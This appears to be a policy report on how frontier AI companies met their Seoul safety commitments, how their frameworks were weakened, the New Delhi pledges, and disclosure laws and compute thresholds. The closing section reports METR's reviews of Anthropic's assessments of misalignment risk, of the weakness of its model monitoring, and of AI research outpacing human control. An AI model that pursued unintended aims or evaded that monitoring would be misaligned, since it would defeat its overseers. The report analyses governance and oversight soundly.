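A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Google also said it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

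The lawmakers based their complaint mainly on clause VIII, and they had a good case. A company can satisfy that clause by answering that no government took part, but Google had declined to answer when journalists asked. In complaining about the late model card, the lawmakers could have relied more on the list of best practices, where Google had affirmed that it would report publicly on each model's capabilities and limitations. Google's best defence is that neither promise has a deadline.

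The signatories had a weaker case on Britain's access. Google's home government is American, so the commitments did not oblige it to give the British institute the model before release.

### What the published frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn to manage risk. But a company that copied the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

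All twelve companies scored under 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, the main requirement of clause II. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven had nothing on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies than to outsiders who want to hold them to account.

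METR took a simpler approach and recorded which elements each framework contains. In December 2025, METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three, so six of the 20 signatories had published the main things that clauses II and IV require.

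Cohere had none of the three. Its framework, published a day after the summit opened, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but the companies had promised frameworks "focused on severe risks", with thresholds. Cohere did little of what clauses II and IV describe.

In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, though its listing for Anthropic relied on the company's own answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs.

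### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

Anthropic received the highest marks in all three of these assessments, so its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a useful test of how far even a leading company complies. The table compares version 3.0, from February 2026, with the eight clauses. It relies on descriptions of the policy in Anthropic's own announcement and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

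| Clause | What Anthropic provides | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models that only its own staff use | Full |
| II. Thresholds | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated AI research | Partial: hard to tell when a model has crossed one |
| III. Safeguards | Filters, access controls and security measures already in use; stronger ones only as recommendations to the whole industry | Partial |
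| IV. Not developing or deploying | A promise to delay, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors | Nominal |
| V. Investment | A public "roadmap" of safety goals, which are not binding | Partial |
| VI. Accountability | A responsible officer, an anonymous channel for staff and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures | Full |
| VII. Public transparency | Published Risk Reports, with passages removed at Anthropic's discretion | Full, within the exceptions |
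| VIII. Role of outsiders | An account of when independent experts must review a Risk Report | Probably full, since companies only have to explain |

The problem with clause II is partly scientific, because it is difficult for even a willing company to enforce a threshold that nobody can locate. Anthropic has found that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

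Anthropic does best on the clauses about information and organisation, and worst on the one that would stop it from releasing a product. Its Risk Reports are valuable to governments that have to rely on public sources. In them, Anthropic assesses the overall level of risk and explains why it went ahead with a model. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer does this in a structured way. But Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway.

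### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic had been weakening its pause promise for some time. In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause development of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024, four months before the Paris summit, it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until it had the required safeguards. Zhu could not find the change in Anthropic's account of that revision.

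Anthropic retained a narrower promise to pause training in some circumstances, and even to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it also said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Clause IV of the Seoul commitments makes no exception for competitors' actions, so Anthropic's policy already fell short of it before 2026.

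Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit ended, removed the remaining general promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold;
- the political climate had turned against regulation;
- a single company could not meet the highest safety requirements alone.

As an example of the last problem, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An executive was blunter, telling TIME in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that he saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

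Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable because they had never expected the company to pause in practice, and they preferred that it state honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

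Their point about honesty is good, but it doesn't help much with the Seoul commitments. If the most safety-minded signatory thinks it can't reasonably stop on its own, clause IV was probably never going to work as a promise each company made separately. Anthropic did at least meet the signatories' condition for changing course by announcing the change and giving its reasons at length.

By November 2026 it had published four more versions of the policy, the latest being version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. These revisions were apparently much smaller. Zhu traced 61 commitments from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found only five material changes.

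### Changes to the other frameworks

Other companies besides Anthropic also loosened their frameworks. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies and found 306 existing commitments that had changed in substance. Three quarters of these changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The table gives examples.

| Company and date of the new version | Before | After | Did the company mention it? |
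|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will "continue to enable external research and government access" | May use outside evaluators at its discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold without the number | In part: it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Will discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | In part: it said it was "adjusting" the schedule |
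| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Yes |
| xAI, June 2026 | Will deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a certain test | General criteria for acceptable risk | No: it published no account of its changes |

OpenAI's change affects governments most directly. Access for officials and researchers was one of the few ways people outside the company could learn more than it chose to publish, and OpenAI dropped its promise of that access without listing this among the twelve changes it announced.

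Meta's change is smaller than it looks. Under the old version, Meta would also have worked to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the new version, it must have strong evidence that its safeguards resist attack before it deploys the model.

Companies weakened some commitments but also added 173 new ones across the 12 revisions, 57 of them in Meta's latest version. Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in its April 2026 revision. These counts can't show whether a longer framework with looser individual commitments is better or worse overall.

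Zhu mainly examined whether readers could learn about the changes from the company's own account. In the Seoul commitments, companies had promised to explain any change of approach publicly. For 64 per cent of the material changes, companies did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. On a more generous test, which only requires companies to name the general subject of a change, the figure falls to 30 per cent. By the stricter test, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the improvements.

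xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so Zhu had to leave it out of those percentages. That is hard to square with its signature in Seoul, whatever one thinks of the changes themselves.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because no second person checked the author's decisions, and versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, did much of the initial classification. They agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether a company had properly announced it. The share of weakenings stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever company one leaves out, so the direction of change does not depend on any single developer.

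The most important promise was to pause on their own as a model approached a red line. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped that pledge. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it could end.

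## What did developers agree to disclose in New Delhi instead?

In New Delhi, developers agreed to publish figures on how people use AI and to improve how they test it in different languages and cultures. They promised nothing new about severe risks. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the commitments on 19 February 2026, five days before Anthropic gave up what was left of its general promise to pause.

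### Who signed

The published lists of signatories differ. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, adds Amazon and Cohere, for a total of eleven. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw calls twelve people on stage by first name only. Singh and colleagues count 13 companies.

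All seven foreign companies on the list of eleven had also signed in Seoul and published a safety framework. The list includes no Chinese companies and none of the eight Seoul signatories that still lack a framework. The New Delhi commitments therefore covered few of the developers that had disclosed least.

The Indian companies were the newcomers, though it is doubtful that they build frontier AI in the strict sense. At the summit, Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that works in 22 Indian languages. But according to another consultancy's review, DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), frontier models are still a goal for Sarvam.

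### Figures on how people use AI

The first pledge is called "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". According to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026), companies will publish statistics based on anonymised and aggregated data, either directly or through international collaborations. The Asia Group reports that they have until the next summit, which is in Geneva in June 2027.

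India wanted this as evidence on jobs, skills and productivity. In a passage quoted by Global Government Forum, its IT ministry also mentioned "mitigating risks associated with technological change", but in context these are mainly risks to people's work.

A company can publish such figures without exposing its users. Suppose a clerk in Chennai pastes a spreadsheet of her colleagues' names and salaries into a chatbot and asks it to find a payroll mistake. The company can have an AI model read the conversation and record only a few labels, such as the type of task and whether it was for work. It then adds up the labels from hundreds of thousands of conversations and publishes the totals, leaving out any group so small that a reader could guess who is in it.

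Anthropic, which publishes such reports, matches conversations to O*NET, an American database of the tasks that make up each occupation. It estimates users' locations from their IP addresses. It ranks only countries with at least 200 conversations in its sample, because smaller samples are unreliable. Such minimums also help protect privacy.

Outsiders can't check the method's labels without reading private conversations. If the model mislabels students' homework as office work, the published figures will be wrong and nobody outside the company is likely to notice. A company could let independent researchers check the labels on conversations that users volunteer, but the pledge doesn't appear to include such a check.

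Zuzanna Warso makes a broader objection in Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026). She thinks the pledge treats the spread of AI as a natural phenomenon, so that companies measure the effects afterwards and nobody first asks where AI is needed. She is right about the timing, although late evidence is still useful to a labour ministry. The timing is a bigger problem for safety, because companies had promised in Seoul to assess a model's risks before releasing it, and usage data exist only once people are using the model.

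### What a labour ministry learns from a usage report

Anthropic's brief on India is a good example of what the first pledge could produce. It covers one week in November 2025 and draws on 975,160 conversations with Claude, 58,098 of them from India.

| Measure | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| Use for work | 51.3% | 46% |
| Use for coursework | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Personal use | 27.8% | 34.7% |
| Average time for a task without AI | 3.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
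| Average time for a task with AI | 14.8 minutes | 15.4 minutes |
| Decisions left to the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.60 | 3.38 |
| Tasks a person could have done alone | 84.6% | 87.9% |

Software accounts for 45.2 per cent of Claude tasks in India, the highest share of any country, and Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi together account for over half of Indian use. India ranks second in the world for total use but only 101st of 116 countries when Anthropic adjusts for working-age population. Claude is evidently helping people who already work in IT much more than anyone else. With this data, an Indian labour official might direct training money to other occupations and states, and watch what happens to junior programmers, since India exports more IT services than any other country.

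The official should be more careful with the time savings. The times without AI have to be estimates, because hardly anyone does the same task both with and without it. Anthropic also concludes that leaving more decisions to AI "appears to be serving Indian users well". Its figures show that Indians delegate more, but not whether the results were good, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a favourable answer.

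A bigger gap is that the brief covers only personal accounts, so a call centre that had replaced half its staff with a system built on Claude would not show up in it. Another is that it covers only one company's users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India before the summit, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported by The Decoder, and they may well use AI differently. Figures from all the signatories in the same categories would give a much better picture. Even then, the ministry would need employment surveys to find out whether faster programmers were earning more or whether their employers had stopped hiring.

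### What a security ministry still doesn't know

Officials responsible for India's security would want to know whether Claude could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, how many people have tried, and how well Anthropic's safeguards work. They would learn from the same brief that nearly half of Indian use concerns software, but not how much of that software was meant to break into other people's computers.

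Aggregation is partly responsible, because it protects users by hiding rare cases, and attempts to cause a catastrophe are rare. If one conversation in a million is about spreading a pathogen, it is either counted in a large category such as scientific work or belongs to a group too small to publish. Losing the rarest cases hardly matters to a labour ministry, but they are the ones a security ministry cares about most.

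A company could also publish totals for misuse, such as the number of requests about biological weapons that its filters blocked in each country. These totals would be useful and would protect users' privacy just as well, although they would leave out the requests that the filters missed. But the Indian government had asked for evidence on jobs and skills.

Even a perfect usage report would leave out other information the officials need, because it isn't in users' conversations. This includes the results of tests on unreleased models, attempts to steal a model, and cases where a model did something its makers had not intended during internal use.

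Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it appeared in the official outcome. DGA Group likewise found that severe risks came up often at side events but rarely in leaders' public discussions.

### Tests in more languages

The second pledge is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Vaishnaw announced "two significant commitments" but listed four, three of which were versions of this one.

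Companies promised to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. They can still choose their own tools and methods, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) uses tuberculosis to explain why translating an English test, the cheapest way to test a model in Hindi, doesn't work well. The disease is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test written for Americans may contain few questions about it. Even a correct Hindi translation would still cover American patients' problems. A model could get an excellent score and then give poor advice to a man in Bihar who has been coughing for weeks and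 is afraid of what his neighbours will think if he goes to a clinic. Indian doctors and patients writing their own test would have included his question.

Many languages have almost no tests. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. The world has about 7,000 languages, so companies will have to choose where to start, presumably with those the most customers speak.

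Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project have shown how to do this better with a set of tests called Samiksha. They developed it with India's community health workers, who know how people look for medical information and what stops them from getting it. The health workers could tell the developers which words patients use and how long they like answers to be, which someone translating an English test wouldn't know.

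This work matters for safety, even though it was not what the governments at Bletchley had in mind. A wrong answer about tuberculosis drugs can kill someone. Poor testing in a language could also leave a gap in the safeguards against severe risks, because a filter built and tested mainly in English may miss a dangerous request in Bhojpuri. A terrorist anywhere could use translation software to exploit that gap.

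The government describes the second pledge as a way to make AI work well for more people and doesn't single out safety. DGA Group reads it as a promise to extend safety testing to more languages, which may be too generous. A company could keep the pledge by measuring how well its model summarises Tamil news articles, without testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Tamil. If companies also test for those refusals, the second pledge could do more for safety than the first.

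### How the pledges compare with Seoul

| | Seoul commitments | New Delhi: usage data | New Delhi: evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | Adoption, jobs and skills | Performance across languages and cultures |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Next summit, June 2027 | None reported |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own, and stops if it can't keep risks below them | None | None |
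| Publication | A safety framework, and openness about following it, with exceptions | Aggregated findings | No reported duty to publish results |
| Independent checking | None required; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | None reported | None reported; outsiders help to develop tests |

The largest difference is that the New Delhi commitments include no thresholds. A company that found its model gave dangerous medical advice in Bengali could keep selling it in Bangladesh without breaking its promise to test.

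The second pledge is also weak on publication. Bhatia and colleagues welcome it but worry that it will become a "box-checking exercise". They want people outside the companies to run evaluations without asking permission or fearing a lawsuit, and they object to schemes in which a company picks its own evaluators. When a company tests its own model, they want it to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities that helped what it has improved. This is reasonable, and cheap compared with building the model.

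The New Delhi commitments are in one respect fairer to countries without frontier developers. When companies signed in Seoul, the UK government said they would take advice on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments. In New Delhi, companies promised to work with governments in general, which could let a health ministry in Kenya, for example, help write the tests.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. But usage statistics would give governments little basis for such an agreement on severe risks.

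### What companies have published since

The deadline for usage data is six months away, so no signatory has missed it. For now, the question is whether the pledge has led anyone to publish something they would otherwise have withheld.

Anthropic's brief on India does not show this, because the company would probably have produced it without any pledge. The brief came out during the summit, when the company was also opening its office in Bengaluru, according to TelecomLive's *Anthropic reveals where India’s AI users are* (2026). The data were three months old by then and came from the fourth report in a regular series. Before the summit, when Anthropic first announced its plans for the office, it had already published findings on how Indians used Claude for technical work, Storyboard18 reported.

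Anthropic was also already improving Claude in ten Indian languages before the summit, where it announced locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, which made the courtroom tool. Those evaluations are close to what the second pledge describes. Cohere's research arm launched models that work in more than 70 languages and can run on local devices. The models may help people whose languages other companies neglect, but a new model doesn't count as an evaluation.

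A pledge to do what a company already does can still be useful, because it makes stopping more embarrassing. It would do more if it brought in companies that publish little, which requires someone to keep track of what companies disclose.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which grew out of talks among the G7 countries and started a year before the New Delhi summit. Organisations report on their own practices, and the OECD publishes the reports online. They can submit a report at any time, and those received by 1 September 2026 will feed into the OECD's next review. The framework gives the signatories an easy place to report, but a company's account of its own work is not an independent check.

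In *Building Momentum*, written the week after the summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI promised to track what companies and governments had agreed at all four summits and how much progress they had made. The usage data will be fairly easy to track, because it only has to check whether each company has published figures by June 2027. The language pledge will be much harder, since a company that has run a few tests in Hindi with a local partner can already claim to have kept it.

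## Where did the demand for safety disclosure go after the summits?

The demand for safety disclosure moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs a voluntary questionnaire for AI companies, and to lawmakers in the European Union, South Korea and a few American states. The new laws require frontier developers to publish some information that was optional at the time of the Paris summit. But the most detailed information goes to officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul, and other governments have no right to see it. Three of the four main laws also apply only to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its 2026 models took fewer.

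### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. At first it was hard to tell who was following the code, so the OECD turned the actions into a set of questions. It launched them as the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

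Companies answer questions in seven areas:

- how they identify and evaluate risks;
- how they manage those risks and keep their systems secure;
- what they publish about their models;
- how they govern themselves and handle incidents;
- how they label content made by AI;
- what safety research they pay for;
- what they do for the wider public interest.

The questions are about practices and policies, so a company can answer all of them without revealing how any model did on a test for biological weapons.

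At the framework's launch, thirteen companies promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. The other six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Meta, xAI and Chinese companies were not among the thirteen. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, some from consultancies, research bodies and universities.

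*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the developers' answers for the OECD. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) reported the encouraging finding that many organisations were developing more sophisticated evaluation methods, but nobody checked the answers.

The answers were also hard to compare. A summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, explains that some organisations described specific models while others described company-wide practices, and that some marked questions "not applicable" when a subject fell outside their role. A reader comparing OpenAI's testing with Google's may therefore be comparing one company's account of a single model with the other's account of its general practices. Only about half of the people who work on AI had heard of the framework, and those who had did not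 know it well. But those who took part reported that writing the answers made it clearer who was responsible for what within their own organisations.

The framework had a small place at the New Delhi summit. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* lists a 55-minute session on 17 February 2026, with hosts including the OECD, Japan's communications ministry and the Indian company Infosys. The declaration that governments endorsed that week does not mention the framework.

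A second version came out on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has a simpler form, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for model developers, application builders and organisations that only use AI. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). They include Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the clothes retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic is not on the list, although it answered the first version.

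The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized businesses to take part, and more did. This does little for disclosure about severe risks, since a retailer that uses a chatbot has nothing to disclose about whether the underlying model can escape human control. Mistral's pledge is more interesting, since a full set of answers would partly make up for the safety framework it never published.

### Who must disclose what, and to whom

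The laws work differently, because officials can demand the information and fine a company that withholds it. All four set a threshold measured in operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer carries out while training a model. A threshold of 10^26 (1 followed by 26 zeros) is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

| Law | Applies from | Threshold for duties on severe risks | What the public gets | What only officials get |
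|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | A summary of the training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation, risk reports and serious incidents, for the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, for the Office of Emergency Services |
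| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as in California | Incidents, for a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | At least 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | No comparable report on severe risks | Results of risk assessment and risk management, for the science ministry |

The EU's law has the widest reach. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of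 its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. One of its chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who had said that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul pledge. The code keeps the safety framework from the Seoul commitments but adds review by an outside body with legal powers, the AI Office. Signatories send the office their framework and a report on the risks, tests and safeguards of each model above the threshold. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They need to publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

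OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it does. If any of Mistral's models exceeds the threshold, Mistral must give the AI Office a safety framework. The office may already have one that has not been made public.

California matters because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to the governor's order on AI safety, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a rule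 could have covered several of the unexplained revisions that Zhu found.

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the removed material as fully as it safely can.

Other information goes only to the state. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to the official digest in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist or foreign diplomat can't get them through a records request.

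Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment, explain the reasoning behind this. Lawmakers who act early may fix the wrong rules in place, and lawmakers who wait may leave people exposed. California's answer was to leave the safety practices to the companies for now, make them disclose the evidence and give officials some power to check it. One of the study's authors is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had found the Seoul promises very general. (He has since moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates.)

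New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then brought it closer to California's law. The main difference is that New York will require companies to report incidents faster, within 72 hours. Illinois has enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

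South Korea's own law now gives it a right, at least on paper, to unpublished information about American models, which the Seoul commitments did not. A developer above the threshold must assess and reduce risks over a model's whole lifecycle, set up a system to deal with accidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative whom officials can contact. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

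The US federal government instead dropped its reporting requirements. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Several bills in Congress would create a federal regulator, but none has become law.

### Do the thresholds cover the strongest models?

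Lawmakers chose operations as their measure because a company can estimate the number before training starts, whereas it can't know what a model can do until it has built and tested it. More operations also tended to produce a more capable model.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave lawmakers a reason to worry when he reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably fewer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He said these included some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities.

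California also counts later training toward its threshold, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Anthropic has clarified that Kaplan's figure already includes these stages, so counting them would not push the total over the threshold, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is at nine times the EU's threshold, so its developer must report to the AI Office. The same model falls just below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea, so the developer has no obligations to those governments for that model, even if it is better than any other at breaking into computer networks.

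SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on the same forum thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue would then require it to publish a framework. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to individual frontier models, as does the duty to report incidents, which the law defines as involving frontier models. Anthropic currently publishes reports on its smaller models anyway, but the law would not require a competitor with equally efficient methods and less interest in safety to do the same.

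Outsiders also struggle to tell which models the law covers. Each company calculates how many operations it used and decides for itself whether the duty applies. California doesn't require companies to publish that number, and if Kaplan is right, the independent estimates are unreliable.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the computing threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In the text of the law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), they noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They did not foresee that frontier models from one of the largest companies would fall below the computing threshold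 within a year.

The EU is better placed because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can also designate models below it that are just as capable. "Considerably fewer" than 10^26 could mean fewer than 10^25, but that seems unlikely for a leading model. Lowering California's threshold to match the EU's would be the simplest fix, though it would also cover more models that pose little danger. The state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

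Another option is to measure the model itself rather than the computation used to train it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures for "loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what they know about writing code and carrying out tasks, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

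These two publications gave outsiders data that companies rarely share, though no summit or law had called for them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has also started to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company, but it can stop publishing them at any time.

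### What Anthropic left out of its public risk report

A company can publish a lot and still withhold information that would change a reader's mind. Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, is a good test of whether this happens because outsiders have read both the public version and a fuller one.

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, includes sections on redactions and unreleased models, and refers to one system only as "Model 2". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights changes since February. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It had also discovered a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months. The Seoul commitments were meant to encourage this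 kind of admission, and Anthropic deserves credit for it, but a health or security ministry would have liked to have the information sooner.

Anthropic gave METR the internal version of its Risk Report, and three METR researchers reviewed the section on misalignment in October. They worked only from the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages from their review or block it, but it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

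Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic had cut from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official in Ottawa who read all 186 pages carefully would therefore have overestimated that monitoring. The withheld examples did not overturn the overall verdict, but they affected how much of the reassurance came from good safeguards. This matters more with each new model, because the argument from limited capability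 weakens as models become more capable.

In November METR, after much closer access, published two further pieces on the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can control. The balance between public and private evidence was worse here. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. That is partly a safety argument, since faster competitors could be dangerous, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

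METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers have to take both judgements largely on trust.

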